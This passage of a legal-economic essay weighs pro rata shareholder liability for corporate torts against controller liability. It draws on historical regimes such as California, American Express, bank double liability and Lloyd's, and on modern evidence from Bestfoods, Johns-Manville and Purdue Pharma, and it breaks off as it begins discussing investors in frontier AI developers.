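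Even when a company has a controlling shareholder, the pro rata rule may raise more than controller liability. Suppose the excess liability is $9 billion, and the controller owns 30% of the shares and has $4 billion of other property. Controller liability would collect at most $4 billion. Under the pro rata rule, the controller would owe $2.7 billion and the other shareholders $6.3 billion, so victims would receive more if the court could collect more than about a fifth of what the others owed. A legislature could combine the rules by billing every shareholder pro rata and making controllers pay whatever the others didn't. That would bring back the thousands of small bills that LoPucki wants to avoid. But an offshore sale by a passive shareholder would then add to the controller's bill, so the controller would have a reason to care who owned the rest of the shares.

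## Past regimes in which shareholders were personally liable

Grundfest predicted that risky shares would end up with people whom courts can't reach, and Alexander doubted that a state could bill thousands of shareholders. Neither claim has been tested directly, because a pro rata rule for torts alone remains a proposal. But until the middle of the nineteenth century, shareholders were commonly liable for all their company's debts, and at a few companies they remained so for much longer. These cases offer some evidence on whether people buy such shares and whether they pay when the company fails.

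| Regime | Period | What an investor could owe |
|---|---|---|
| English joint-stock companies | Until 1855 | All the company's unpaid debts, jointly and severally |
| California companies | 1849 to 1931 | A pro rata share of each debt |
| American Express | About 1850 to 1965 | A pro rata share of the company's unpaid debts |
| American banks | Mostly 1860s to 1930s | Up to the face value of the shares, on top of the money invested |
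| City of Glasgow Bank | Failed in 1878 | All the bank's unpaid debts, jointly and severally |
| Lloyd's of London | Large losses in the 1990s | The investor's own share of each loss, without limit |

### English companies before 1855

Before 1844, English manufacturers had difficulty getting a corporate charter, which made a business a legal person. Large firms therefore operated as unincorporated joint-stock companies, which were in effect partnerships whose members could sell their shares. Each member was personally liable for all the firm's debts. Hansmann and Kraakman report that almost 1,000 of these companies existed by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders, and that people had traded such shares since the seventeenth century.

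An 1844 law let companies register but did not limit their members' liability. A registered company could own property that its members' personal creditors could not seize, and it could sue and be sued in its own name (Weinstein 2005, *Don't Leave Home Without It*). In return, it had to file audited accounts twice a year and publish a list of its shareholders. Parliament made limited liability generally available in 1855 and 1856, though not yet to banks and insurers.

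Most of the great advances of the Industrial Revolution came before England's limited liability reform. Steel mills and nearly all of Manchester's textile industry were partnerships with unlimited liability. Railways and canals had limited liability, written into the Acts of Parliament they already needed to acquire land. Thirty years after the reform, according to Carney, only about a tenth of England's important firms had incorporated, so large businesses could grow without limited liability. *A new understanding of the history of limited liability* (Harris 2020) also disputes the familiar story that the rule developed in a straight line.

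However, many companies reduced their shareholders' exposure by writing into contracts that a creditor could collect only from the company's own assets. Hansmann and Kraakman presume that these terms did not bind accident victims, who had signed no contract. Where a company used the terms consistently, its shareholders would have had limited liability for contract debts and unlimited liability for torts, which is roughly what the 1991 proposal recommends. But each English shareholder could owe the whole tort judgment, whereas the proposal would limit each shareholder to a pro rata share.

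Carney reports that the main argument for reforming the 1844 law was that it had not brought enough money into new businesses, and that wealthy people in particular stayed away. By 1855 some English firms were registering in France and the United States. The reluctance of wealthy investors is what one would expect under joint and several liability, because the richest shareholder has the most to lose. It is weaker evidence against a pro rata rule, which doesn't single out the rich.

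### Manufacturers in New England

American states granted charters more freely, but several made shareholders of manufacturing companies liable without limit. Massachusetts did so by a general law from 1808 to 1830, while neighbouring New Hampshire adopted limited liability in 1816. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that the states that adopted limited liability late had no conspicuous disadvantage in industrial development.

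That is a coarse test, because a state's industry also depends on things like water power, ports and skilled workers. Comparing the growth of two states would not reveal whether unlimited liability had raised the cost of capital by one percentage point. Kevin Forbes, an economist who studied the same period, concluded that limited liability improved New England firms' access to capital. Carney adds that competition from neighbouring states pushed the slower legislatures to change. Unlimited liability probably held industry back without crippling it.

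### California's pro rata rule

California made shareholders liable pro rata for a company's contract debts and torts from 1849, when it adopted its first constitution, until 1931. A creditor did not have to sue the company first, and a shareholder who paid could not recover the money from the company (Weinstein 2000, *Limited Liability in California*). If a company owed a supplier $10,000, a holder of 2% of the shares owed the supplier $200. If the company's debts came to $1 million, she owed $20,000 in total, but the supplier could still collect only $200 from her. To recover the full $10,000, the supplier had to win against every shareholder, and each could dispute whether the company owed the money.

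A creditor could also waive the liability by contract, and it lasted only three years from the date the company took on the obligation. A shareholder therefore owed nothing on a ten-year bond if the company defaulted in the fifth year.

California's rule also covered companies from outside the state, for debts from their business there. But in 1905 and 1906, English courts refused to make an English shareholder pay the Californian debts of an English company, because English law gave him limited liability. This is a small example of the problem that Hansmann and Kraakman consider their hardest, shareholders whose home courts won't enforce their liability.

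California abolished shareholders' personal liability in stages. Voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1928, and from August 1929 a company could get limited liability by adding "Limited" or "Ltd." to its name. A second amendment passed in 1930, and a new corporate code made limited liability standard in 1931.

Mark Weinstein, a finance scholar at the University of Southern California, used these changes to test what limited liability was worth to shareholders. He compared the monthly returns of six California companies on the New York Stock Exchange, all oil companies or utilities, with those of eight similar companies incorporated elsewhere, from 1926 to 1935. If investors valued limited liability, the California shares should have done better in the twelve months when the reform moved forward. The difference was about 0.2 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from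 zero.

One month, January 1929, did show a gain, but Weinstein's check of daily prices found that the utilities rose in the last three days of the month, after legislators had introduced the relevant bills by the 18th. Smaller California companies, whose price records are poor, did slightly worse than the market over the twelve months. Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, again reports no evidence of an effect on share prices.

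Companies also behaved as though the change mattered little. Of the six listed companies, only Southern California Edison changed its name to get limited liability early. The board minutes of another, Pacific Lighting, don't mention the subject. Across the state, the number of companies changing their names fell by more than 15% in the first year when a name change could bring limited liability. Weinstein (2005) concludes in *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers* that it was lawyers who had wanted the reform.

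With only six companies, the share price test could have missed a modest effect. The true effect might also have been small. Lenders may have charged less while they could pursue shareholders and more afterwards, so that shareholders gained little. Or perhaps nobody expected the shareholders of a listed company to pay. Weinstein found no appellate case in which a creditor had tried to collect from them, and he found no class action for a tort against a California company between 1900 and 1928.

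Leonce Bargeron and Kenneth Lehn studied the same rule and reached a different conclusion. In extracts published in *La relevancia de la responsabilidad limitada* (2012), on the company-law blog Derecho Mercantil España, they report that shares in companies outside California traded more than five times as often as shares in California companies while the rule was in force. In the October 1929 crash, California shares fell 12% after adjusting for the market, against 3% for the comparison group. They conclude that investors did think their personal property was at risk. They also find that California companies had less risky assets than similar companies elsewhere.

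The trading result is the most troubling for the pro rata rule, because Hansmann and Kraakman expect the stock market to work normally under it. California companies may have traded less for other reasons, such as their distance from New York, so the rule need not explain the whole gap. Investors also had to consider every debt a California company might leave unpaid, while the 1991 proposal covers only torts. The October 1929 result rests on one extraordinary month. The two studies suggest that liability affected trading and the risks companies took more than it affected share values.

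### American Express

American Express began around 1850 as a delivery business and remained an unincorporated joint-stock company until 1965. It was probably the last large American company with publicly traded shares whose shareholders were personally liable for its debts. Peter Grossman showed in a 1995 study that investors traded the shares actively.

The company had kept this legal form, which its lawyers called its "most valuable asset", mainly because it suited the managers. According to Weinstein, who draws on Grossman, the board chose its own successors and held no shareholder meetings. It also published no reports, so competitors couldn't see how much the company earned by investing the money customers had paid for traveller's cheques they hadn't yet spent.

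Sophisticated investors bought the shares anyway. In October 1963, 25 American investment funds owned 6.3% of American Express. This counts against Grundfest's prediction, since an American court could easily reach these funds. But American Express never returned to the stock market for new capital, so its history shows that people will trade such shares but doesn't show whether a growing company could raise billions by selling them. Ordinary investors were also not directly exposed to the liability for much of the period, because the Chase bank bought 97% of the shares in 1929 and its stake later passed to a separate corporation that held them until 1950.

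Shareholders' personal liability came close to mattering in November 1963. An American Express subsidiary ran warehouses and issued receipts for the goods stored there, which customers used as security for loans. One customer, Anthony DeAngelis, claimed to have 850 million pounds of vegetable oil in tanks in New Jersey. The tanks held mostly water and probably no more than 3.5 million pounds of oil. The subsidiary had issued receipts for 805 million pounds, worth about $80 million, but had only $100,000 in capital. Investigators could have detected the fraud from official statistics, which put the country's entire stock of soybean oil at less than DeAngelis claimed to own.

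American Express shares fell from $60 to $30 within days. At the end of December, newspapers reported that claims might reach $150 million, when the company had a market value of about $162 million. Some funds sold their shares and others bought more.

American Express, whose own shareholders had unlimited liability, first relied on limited liability itself, arguing that it owed nothing because the subsidiary was a separate corporation. It then said it felt a moral obligation to pay something, and eventually settled for $60 million, or $32 million after tax. Because the company paid the settlement itself, the case never tested whether a court could have collected from the shareholders.

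American Express was already planning to incorporate before the fraud. New York passed a law in April 1964 that let it do so and keep its name, and shareholders approved the plan a year later. The law left shareholders liable for anything the company already owed, so incorporating did not free them from the oil claims. An earlier draft of *Don't Buy Shares without It* (Weinstein 2008) reported that the change had little effect on the share price but that the shares became less risky. Some of that fall in risk may have come from the settlement of the oil claims, which removed a large uncertainty at about the same time.

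### Canadian income trusts

The clearest evidence that investors care about liability comes from a more recent change, examined in a study of 70 Canadian income trusts in businesses ranging from restaurants to oil. These trusts were listed businesses whose investors did not automatically have limited liability until provincial legislatures granted it by statute. In most comparisons of this kind, the companies chose their own legal form, so safer companies might have been more likely to choose unlimited liability. Here the law changed for all of the trusts, according to a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the study (2020).

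Koskinen, Nguyen and Pandes (2021) found that the trusts' prices rose around the changes in the law. Institutions then bought more of them, and the trusts raised more outside money, invested more, and became more profitable but also riskier. The effects were stronger for energy trusts, which face larger potential liabilities.

This is the opposite of Weinstein's result for California, and the study has a larger and more varied sample. The result implies that personal liability had been holding back investment. A supporter of the pro rata rule could reply that some of the extra risk and profit came at the expense of people outside the trusts, and that the rule is meant to hold back dangerous investment. The trusts' prices and profits can't settle this, because they don't include victims' losses.

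### Double liability and the creditors' bill

For most of the nineteenth century, American lawmakers imposed a milder form of liability on bank shareholders, called double liability. If a bank failed and couldn't pay its creditors, the holder of a $100 share lost the share and owed up to another $100 (*Extended Liability at Early American Banks*). According to Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, about half the states had double liability by the early 1850s. Schwarcz, in *The governance structure of shadow banking*, traces the national rule to the 1863 law that created federally chartered banks. The senator who proposed it wanted to protect the banks' creditors and discourage excessive risk.

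Bodenhorn found that double liability was associated with more concentrated ownership but had little effect on how easily shareholders could sell. It also raised the price of the banks' debt, presumably because creditors valued the extra protection. Benjamin Esty (1998) compared banks operating under different liability rules in the same period and found that those with stricter liability held fewer risky assets. Together with the California and Canadian results, this is fairly consistent evidence that owners take fewer risks when they have more to lose.

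The banks also provide the best evidence on collection. The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller studied the system's records in 1992 and, according to Weinstein, concluded that it worked reasonably well and recovered significant sums from shareholders. Once a court had found that a national bank was insolvent and still owed money, a person billed for an assessment could dispute only whether she was a shareholder. In California she could also have disputed the underlying debt.

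For ordinary companies, courts reached a similar result through the creditors' bill, a single lawsuit that established what the company owed to all its creditors and what each shareholder had to contribute. Otherwise, every creditor might have needed a separate judgment against every shareholder, as in the Peoria example. Courts in other states treated the judgment in a creditors' bill as final, and a shareholder there could raise only personal defences, for instance that she owned 50 shares and not 500.

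This largely answers Alexander's practical objection. The administrators of failed banks and companies billed large numbers of scattered shareholders using nineteenth-century record-keeping, and the courts did not let each shareholder reargue the case. It is a weaker answer to her objection about jurisdiction. A shareholder of a federally chartered bank, or of a company whose home state imposed double liability, had bought shares in an institution created under the law that made her liable. Under the 1991 proposal, Illinois would be billing the shareholders of a Delaware company. California reached the shareholders of outside companies, but creditors there had to win against each shareholder individually.

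The amounts were also much easier to pay. If a bank with $1 million of shares at face value failed with $3 million of unpaid debts, its shareholders owed at most $1 million between them. If a listed company's excess liability were five times its value, the most that Hansmann and Kraakman expect, each shareholder would owe far more. Significant recoveries under a cap don't show that courts could collect the larger sum.

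Double liability did not survive the Great Depression. Schwarcz writes that people came to see it as unfair to shareholders who had no say in how their bank was run. Carney notes that federal deposit insurance and closer supervision took its place. The Depression also exposed a weakness that any such rule would share. Many banks failed just when their shareholders had lost much of their other wealth, so shareholders owed money when they were least able to pay.

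### The City of Glasgow Bank and Lloyd's of London

The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in October 1878, after its directors had used false accounts to hide bad loans for years. Its shareholders were jointly and severally liable for everything it owed. The liquidators demanded several times the face value of each person's stock. When many shareholders couldn't pay, the liquidators made a second, much larger demand on those who still had money. The demands ruined most shareholders, and the bank's creditors were eventually repaid in full.

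The damage was so severe because richer shareholders had to cover what the others could not pay. Suppose a bank is £5 million short and has 1,000 equal shareholders, of whom 800 can pay only £1,000 each. Under the pro rata rule, each shareholder owes £5,000. The 800 pay £800,000, the other 200 pay £1 million, and the creditors lose £3.2 million. Under joint and several liability, the 200 must cover the remaining £4.2 million, or £21,000 each, and the creditors lose nothing if the 200 can find the money. A pro rata rule would have spared many of the Glasgow shareholders but left more of the loss with the depositors.

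Unlimited liability did not stop the bank's directors from gambling, although they were shareholders and stood to lose everything. Once a bank is secretly insolvent, its owners may feel they have little more to lose, and other shareholders can't restrain managers who falsify the accounts. One collapse doesn't show that liability failed in general, since a bank that lent cautiously because its owners were afraid of ruin would not have made the news. But the collapse had a clear political effect, and Acheson and Turner (2008) titled their study of it *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*. British banks soon turned to limited liability, though some could still demand a reserve sum from shareholders. According to Carney, this lasted in some cases until the 1960s.

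Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, came closer to the pro rata rule that Hansmann and Kraakman propose. For most of its history, wealthy individuals called Names backed its policies with everything they owned. They were not shareholders, but each Name owed only his or her own share of a loss. From the late 1980s, Lloyd's faced large American asbestos and pollution claims on old policies, along with a run of natural and industrial disasters. The losses came to billions of pounds, and some Names lost their homes.

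Many Names refused to pay and sued. They argued that insiders at Lloyd's had known about the asbestos claims and recruited new investors to share the cost. In the mid-1990s Lloyd's offered a settlement that reduced the bills, and the great majority accepted. English courts ruled that those who rejected it had to pay first and pursue their fraud claims separately. American courts generally enforced the resulting judgments against Names who lived in the United States.

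The Lloyd's losses are the nearest thing to a real test of mass tort claims reaching individual investors. Most of these investors, known as Names, did pay something, but collection took years of litigation and a large discount. Lloyd's also had an advantage over an accident victim, because each Name had signed an agreement accepting unlimited liability and the authority of the English courts, which someone who buys shares through a broker has not done. Unlimited liability did not make the Names careful, as few of them understood the policies they were backing. Lloyd's later admitted companies with limited liability, which now provide most of its capital.

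### Applying this history to catastrophic torts

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that if companies could survive joint and several liability for all their debts, they could surely survive pro rata liability for torts alone. The argument is persuasive about survival, but less useful for predicting what investors would pay for shares. Under the old regimes, shareholders benefited from their liability because lenders who could pursue them would accept a lower interest rate, whereas liability to accident victims brings no such discount.

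For the same reason, Weinstein's findings offer less support for the pro rata rule than they may appear to. The rule is supposed to make managers careful by lowering the share price of dangerous companies. If ending shareholder liability in California had no effect on prices because lenders adjusted, that is little evidence about torts. If it had no effect because investors never expected to pay, a modern rule that courts did not enforce could also leave prices unchanged.

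Large torts hardly feature in any of these regimes except Lloyd's. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that accidents big enough to bankrupt a listed company were rare before the twentieth century, and that lawmakers had contracts in mind when they chose a single rule for all debts. They say this is why the spread of limited liability does not prove that it is the better rule for torts. It also means the survival of unlimited liability doesn't prove much about torts. Under California's three-year limit, for instance, shareholders would probably have escaped most claims for a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

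Lawmakers can treat one group of creditors differently from others. Six American states once made shareholders liable for unpaid wages, and New York long imposed this liability on a company's ten largest shareholders. These laws left liability for other debts unchanged, so a special rule for torts would not be legally novel.

Some conditions for unlimited liability have improved since these regimes ended. Hansmann and Kraakman point to better insurance and record-keeping, and to pension and mutual funds that can spread a loss across many companies. Subsidiaries, which would be the rule's main target, were rare and often illegal when limited liability became standard in the United States. There is therefore little historical evidence about parent companies, which would be the easiest shareholders to find and the most able to pay. But it is easier now to own shares from abroad, and the English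 decisions of 1905 and 1906 show that a shareholder's own courts may refuse to enforce the liability.

People also tend to want limited liability most when large claims become likely. Carney notes that American law and accounting firms, whose partners had traditionally owed all the firm's debts, rapidly adopted limited liability after the failure of many savings banks exposed them to catastrophic claims. The bank shareholders of the 1930s, the British banks of the 1870s and Lloyd's all moved away from personal liability after a disaster forced people to pay. Investors who expected the same to happen again might not worry much about the pro rata rule. That would be risky, because such reforms usually apply only to later debts. The Glasgow shareholders still had to pay, and the 1964 law on American Express left its shareholders liable for the oil claims.

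## Modern data and cases on companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Most of the shareholders who paid under the old regimes were covering bank deposits and trade debts, so their history doesn't show whether limited liability makes companies more dangerous. Modern pollution records are more useful. Since 1987, American factories have had to report the toxic chemicals they release, and two court decisions have changed who bears the cost when a polluter goes bankrupt, so researchers can compare companies before and after the decisions. How often victims go unpaid is harder to establish, because nobody seems to keep a count.

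### Small firms in hazardous industries

Some diseases appear decades after a worker breathes in the chemical that caused them, and a small firm may close long before then. This gives a large company another reason to hand its dangerous work to small firms, as the oil companies in the earlier example could do with their tankers.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that companies split off hazardous work to limit their liability. They argued that changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s had given companies a reason to do so, and they studied how quickly small firms formed between 1967 and 1980. The rate rose noticeably in the more hazardous industries compared with the overall trend in industry. They concluded that tort liability may not be a good way to control such hazards.

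Hansmann and Kraakman argue that splitting off the work saves money only because the small firm's owners have limited liability, so the same finding could equally be a reason to reconsider limited liability. They also note that Ringleb and Wiggins do not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. The pro rata rule would reach the parent companies if the new firms were subsidiaries, but it would recover almost nothing if they belonged to individuals with little other property.

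The increase may also have had other causes. The federal workplace safety agency began work in 1971, and small firms may have multiplied partly because its inspectors visit them less often. Hansmann and Kraakman write that a desire to avoid liability was the primary motive of a very large proportion of the small firms entering these industries. That motive can't be inferred from a count of new firms, though some large companies have been open about their reasons. Philip Morris said it had created its holding company partly to insulate each business from the others' liabilities, and after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil.

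*Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares states that made polluters strictly liable for toxic waste with states that didn't. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases when the analysis allows for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt it. Small firms, which had less to lose, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Liability therefore seems to make companies more careful on the whole, but to work less well on those that can't pay.

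### The *Bestfoods* decision as an experiment

The best modern evidence comes from *Bestfoods*, the 1998 decision that narrowed parent companies' liability under CERCLA. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, and if a subsidiary is bankrupt, the government may try to collect from the parent. Before 1998, its chances of collecting depended on where the plant was. In some regions, federal appeals courts held a parent liable as an operator if it had the power to control the subsidiary or was involved in its daily business. In the others, a parent paid only if a court pierced the corporate veil.

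*Bestfoods* ended the broader tests, so a parent could appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable for its waste. Parents with plants in the regions that had used the broader tests gained protection, while little changed elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as an experiment. They studied nearly 7,000 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with about half of the observations coming from the affected regions. They compared the change in pollution at plants in those regions with the change at similar plants elsewhere. For example, if pollution rose 3% in the first group and fell 4% in the second, the estimated effect of the decision would be 7%. They also compared plants with the same parent, such as one in New York, where protection increased, and one in Texas, where it didn't.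 A company-wide change, such as a new chief executive, would have affected both plants.

They concentrated on pollution of the ground, because that is what CERCLA clean-ups mostly deal with.

| Plants | Change in ground pollution after *Bestfoods* |
|---|---|
| All plants owned by subsidiaries | Up 5% to 9% |
| Those whose parent was listed on a stock market | Up about 17% |
| Those whose subsidiary had a weak credit score | Up about 9% |
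| Those whose subsidiary had a strong credit score | No increase |
| Plants with no parent company | No detectable change |

The last row is an important check for other causes. If something else had changed in the affected regions in 1998, such as the local economy, independent plants there should have polluted more too. The trends were also flat before the decision, and the result held when Akey and Appel removed any one region or looked only at neighbouring states on either side of the legal divide. Air and water pollution, which CERCLA clean-ups rarely address, did not change detectably. Pollution from chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as pollution from other chemicals.

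The exact percentages are less certain than the direction, because nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution and the estimate depends somewhat on how one treats those zeros. The increase is also modest in absolute terms. The typical plant that did pollute the ground released about 2,000 pounds of a given chemical a year, so a 9% increase would be roughly 185 pounds.

### Why the pollution rose

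The factories did not produce more or hire more workers after the decision, but they made fewer changes to equipment and production methods that prevent pollution, such as upgrading a conveyor to stop losing cobalt, as one battery manufacturer did. Akey and Appel put the fall at about 15% to 35%, depending on the comparison. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline. The fall fits Shavell's prediction that an owner with less to lose spends less on precautions. The unchanged output does not support his other prediction, that she also does too much of the dangerous activity. However, much of the cost of preventing or cleaning up ground pollution is fixed, so it barely affects the most profitable level of output.

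As expected, the decision mattered most when bankruptcy was a real possibility, since a parent's liability is irrelevant while the subsidiary can pay. The rise in pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, and it was about three times as large where the parent was closer to financial distress. Subsidiaries also became financially weaker after *Bestfoods*. The share with a high-risk credit score, normally 4.3%, rose by about one percentage point, although Akey and Appel could not confirm that more of them closed.

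Executive pay seems to have played a part too. Share options are worth more when a company's share price swings widely, because executives gain if the price soars but lose nothing further once the options are worthless. Pollution rose at companies whose executives' pay was most sensitive to such swings, and did not rise detectably at the rest. How strongly pay rose with the share price made no difference, which counts slightly against Hansmann and Kraakman's view that shareholder liability would influence managers through the share price. Akey and Appel warn that the affected and unaffected plants within these smaller groups differed in several ways, so none of the comparisons between kinds of company is as reliable as the main result.

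Investors appear to have noticed the change. In the five to ten trading days after the Supreme Court heard the case, shares of parent companies with more of their plants in the affected regions outperformed those of other parents by roughly 0.8% to 1.5%. The shares did not react to the ruling itself, perhaps because the hearing had made the outcome clear.

### From parent companies to ordinary shareholders

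The *Bestfoods* result is good evidence for making parents liable, but much weaker evidence that billing thousands of small shareholders would make their company safer. A parent can order its subsidiary to install better equipment, usually keeps its shares for years, and is a single defendant whose assets are fairly easy to find. Someone with a hundred shares of a listed company can't give it orders and can sell within seconds.

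The strong response of listed parents is still relevant because their own shareholders were mostly dispersed, yet managers cut precautions when the company had less to lose. Dispersed ownership evidently doesn't stop managers from responding to a loss that would fall on the company. Hansmann and Kraakman left partly open whether managers would respond to a loss that fell on shareholders after the company had failed, and we can't tell from *Bestfoods*. The decision also removed liability, whereas the pro rata rule would add it, and companies might be quicker to skip new equipment than to install it.

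Evidence about lenders comes closer to the case of passive investors. A 2008 court decision involving Apex Oil meant that bankruptcy no longer wiped out certain clean-up obligations, which left less money for a bankrupt polluter's creditors. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), the decision lowered the price of affected companies' bonds and raised the interest they paid on loans. Pollution then fell at companies that released the chemicals in question and were close to bankruptcy.

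In Che and Spier's taxi example, making the lender bear more of the loss had the opposite effect, because it left the entrepreneur with less to lose. The Apex result suggests that lenders to larger companies have enough influence over them to outweigh this. Banks can write conditions into a loan and refuse to renew it, but ordinary shareholders have no such power, so the result is encouraging for the pro rata rule but not conclusive.

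### How large is the total loss?

LoPucki, who argues for controller liability, estimates a much larger harm than a 5% to 9% increase in one kind of pollution. He puts the cost that business owners shifted to other people in 2017 at $4.3 trillion, about a fifth of American economic output, and thinks the true figure is probably much higher. In the abstract of his article, he attributes this loss to limited liability and suggests that the rule may be the largest single drag on the American economy.

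LoPucki took the estimate from Simkovic, who had taken it from Ralph Estes and adjusted it for inflation. Estes, an accountant, added up the "social costs" of American business in the mid-1990s and arrived at $2.618 trillion a year. The largest item was $1.2 trillion for price-fixing, monopolies and deceptive advertising. Workplace cancer accounted for $274.7 billion and the health effects of air pollution for $225.9 billion. Estes combined studies by different organisations that had used different methods. He called the total conservative because he left out some harms, including serious pesticide poisoning.

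Simkovic concedes that including monopoly prices may stretch the idea of shifting costs onto others. Without the $1.2 trillion for monopoly prices, the total for 2017 would be about $2.3 trillion, or 12% of output. He also gives a smaller tally from 1999, worth $897 billion in 2017, covering cigarettes, unsafe vehicles, workplace injuries and workplace cancer. But its cancer figure is the same $274.7 billion that Estes used, so this tally is not an independent check.

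The bigger problem is that Estes counted harm done by every kind of business, including partnerships whose owners have unlimited liability. Much of that harm has nothing to do with companies that can't pay. A profitable factory whose smoke is legal, or whose victims can't prove what made them ill, would harm its neighbours just as much if its shareholders were liable. The whole $4.3 trillion would be a loss from limited liability only if businesses did no harm without the rule. Simkovic used the figure more cautiously, to argue that the problem deserves attention even if Estes's estimate was five times too high. The figure is reasonable evidence that businesses do a great deal of harm they don't pay for, but it isn't an estimate of how much of that harm limited liability causes.

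### Where are the unpaid victims?

Schley (2020), in *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?*, calls limited liability a "phantom problem". If it were as dangerous as its critics believe, he argues, there should be many examples of companies failing to compensate their victims, but there are few. He thinks insurers, lenders, directors and officers all want the company to stay solvent, and so protect potential victims too. He also cites Weinstein's finding that California share prices did not rise when shareholders gained limited liability. Prices should have risen if limited liability had let shareholders shift costs onto victims.

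Examples are less scarce than they appear. As in the earlier case of the $150 million accident, victims who know that a company can't pay will settle for less, and no court records a shortfall. Simkovic adds that regulators may reduce their demands for the same reason, and that some victims never sue. Companies also disappear without going bankrupt. An owner can sell the assets, collect the money and dissolve the company, and in most states the buyer doesn't take on its old liabilities.

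Another reason is that most insolvent companies are small, as Verstein points out. A petrol station, for example, may close without setting aside money to clean up fuel that has leaked into the ground, and few people outside the neighbourhood hear about it.

Large companies have left big environmental bills unpaid too. Akey and Appel list three that faced government CERCLA claims of more than $1 billion each: Lyondell Chemical ($4.8 billion), Assarco ($3.6 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion). All three went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of what it claimed. The claims were not judgments, so the companies may have owed less. The losses are easy to overlook because the unpaid creditor was a federal agency and taxpayers covered them.

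Schley's point about lenders is true up to the value of their loans. Simkovic gives the example of a company with $50 million of shareholders' money and $50 million of debt. Its lenders care about any accident that could reduce the company's value below $50 million. But if an accident destroys the company, they lose the same $50 million whether it does $100 million of harm or $10 billion. They therefore have no reason to prevent the additional harm, which limited liability leaves with the victims.

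The share price argument also looks weaker after *Bestfoods*. Limited liability in California protected shareholders mainly from lenders, who could respond by charging more. *Bestfoods* protected parent companies from clean-up costs, and the shares of the companies that benefited most did rise, as Schley says they should if owners can shift costs onto others.

None of this shows how often accident victims go unpaid. Schley's critics explain convincingly why a low count would be misleading, but they could give the same explanation even if few victims went unpaid.

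### Johns-Manville: the money runs out

Johns-Manville, a large asbestos company, left most of its victims short. It filed for bankruptcy in 1982, while its business was still running, because of the lawsuits it expected. The trust for its victims started with $1.7 billion and still owed $6 billion when the money ran out. If it had divided the original sum among all claimants in proportion to their claims, each would have received roughly 22 cents on the dollar. Instead, those who settled early did much better than those still waiting. Courts later approved a new arrangement, under which the trust has paid only a small percentage of each claim's value.

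Those who waited had often fallen ill later, and they could not have moved up the queue. Insurers and lenders had not prevented the harm either, although asbestos had been a well-known danger for decades before the bankruptcy.

Under the pro rata rule, Johns-Manville's shareholders would have owed the billions the company could not pay, but they may not have been the shareholders who profited from the asbestos sales. The company sold asbestos through the 1940s and 1950s, but its managers probably did not think overwhelming claims were highly likely until the 1970s, when courts began to rule for insulation workers. Investors who had collected the dividends and sold their shares before then would have paid nothing, apart from any discount in the sale price. The rule would have raised more money for the victims but done little to change the decisions that injured them.

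### Purdue Pharma: the owners pay

The Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and regulators about how addictive the drug was. In 2020 it pleaded guilty again, to paying kickbacks to doctors and misleading federal regulators about its efforts to stop illegal use. According to Verstein, the company distributed $11 billion to its owners. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing claims far larger than it could pay.

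The Sacklers, who did not file for bankruptcy themselves, offered to contribute to Purdue's settlement if the court ended the opioid lawsuits against them, including those of victims who objected. In 2021 a bankruptcy judge approved a plan under which they would have paid $4.325 billion (Purdue Pharma 2021). A district judge overturned that plan, several states held out for more, and the family's contribution rose to about $6 billion. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* that a bankruptcy court may not cancel claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the people holding those claims consent.

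The family now needed its opponents' agreement. According to Verus' *The Purdue Pharma Bankruptcy*, the replacement plan let creditors refuse to release the Sacklers if they accepted lower compensation. Davis Polk, the company's law firm, put the family's contribution at up to $6.5 to $7 billion in *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. The Supreme Court's ruling does not account for the whole increase since 2021, because about $1.7 billion of it came before the ruling and at most $1 billion afterwards.

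The settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, when Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, owned by a non-profit foundation. The Sacklers first paid $1.5 billion. They owe another $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in May 2029, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. The payments run for 15 years, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures Approval of Purdue Bankruptcy Plan* (2025). If the rest arrives in equal instalments and money earns 5% a year, the family's whole contribution was worth a little over $5 billion when the payments began.

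Most of the money goes to governments for treating and preventing addiction. Individual victims share up to $865 million. Newser's *Sackler Family Is Out of the Opioid Business for Good* reports likely payments of around $8,000 or $16,000 to those who can prove they had an OxyContin prescription. Many can't prove this. About 40% of individual claims had already failed by the time the plan took effect, according to NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*.

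So owners sometimes do pay billions under limited liability. But the Sacklers were unusually exposed. Family members had sat on Purdue's board, so plaintiffs could accuse them of personal wrongdoing, and creditors could try to recover money that Purdue had paid out when it should have kept it for its debts. A passive shareholder of a listed company would face neither kind of claim. The family also kept part of what it had received, though some of the $11 billion had gone on taxes.

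Under shareholder liability, the creditors would have needed only a judgment against Purdue and proof of who owned it. The family owned the whole company, so it would have owed the whole shortfall, and the creditors could have bargained from a much stronger position. They still might not have collected much more, because the family held much of its fortune in trusts, some of them abroad.

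## What the rule would mean for investors in frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have owners very unlike the Sacklers. A few of the world's richest companies hold large stakes in them, and a court could easily find those companies. The other owners include a charitable foundation, employees, investment funds and foreign investors, and a court would collect much less from some of them.

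### Who owns the developers

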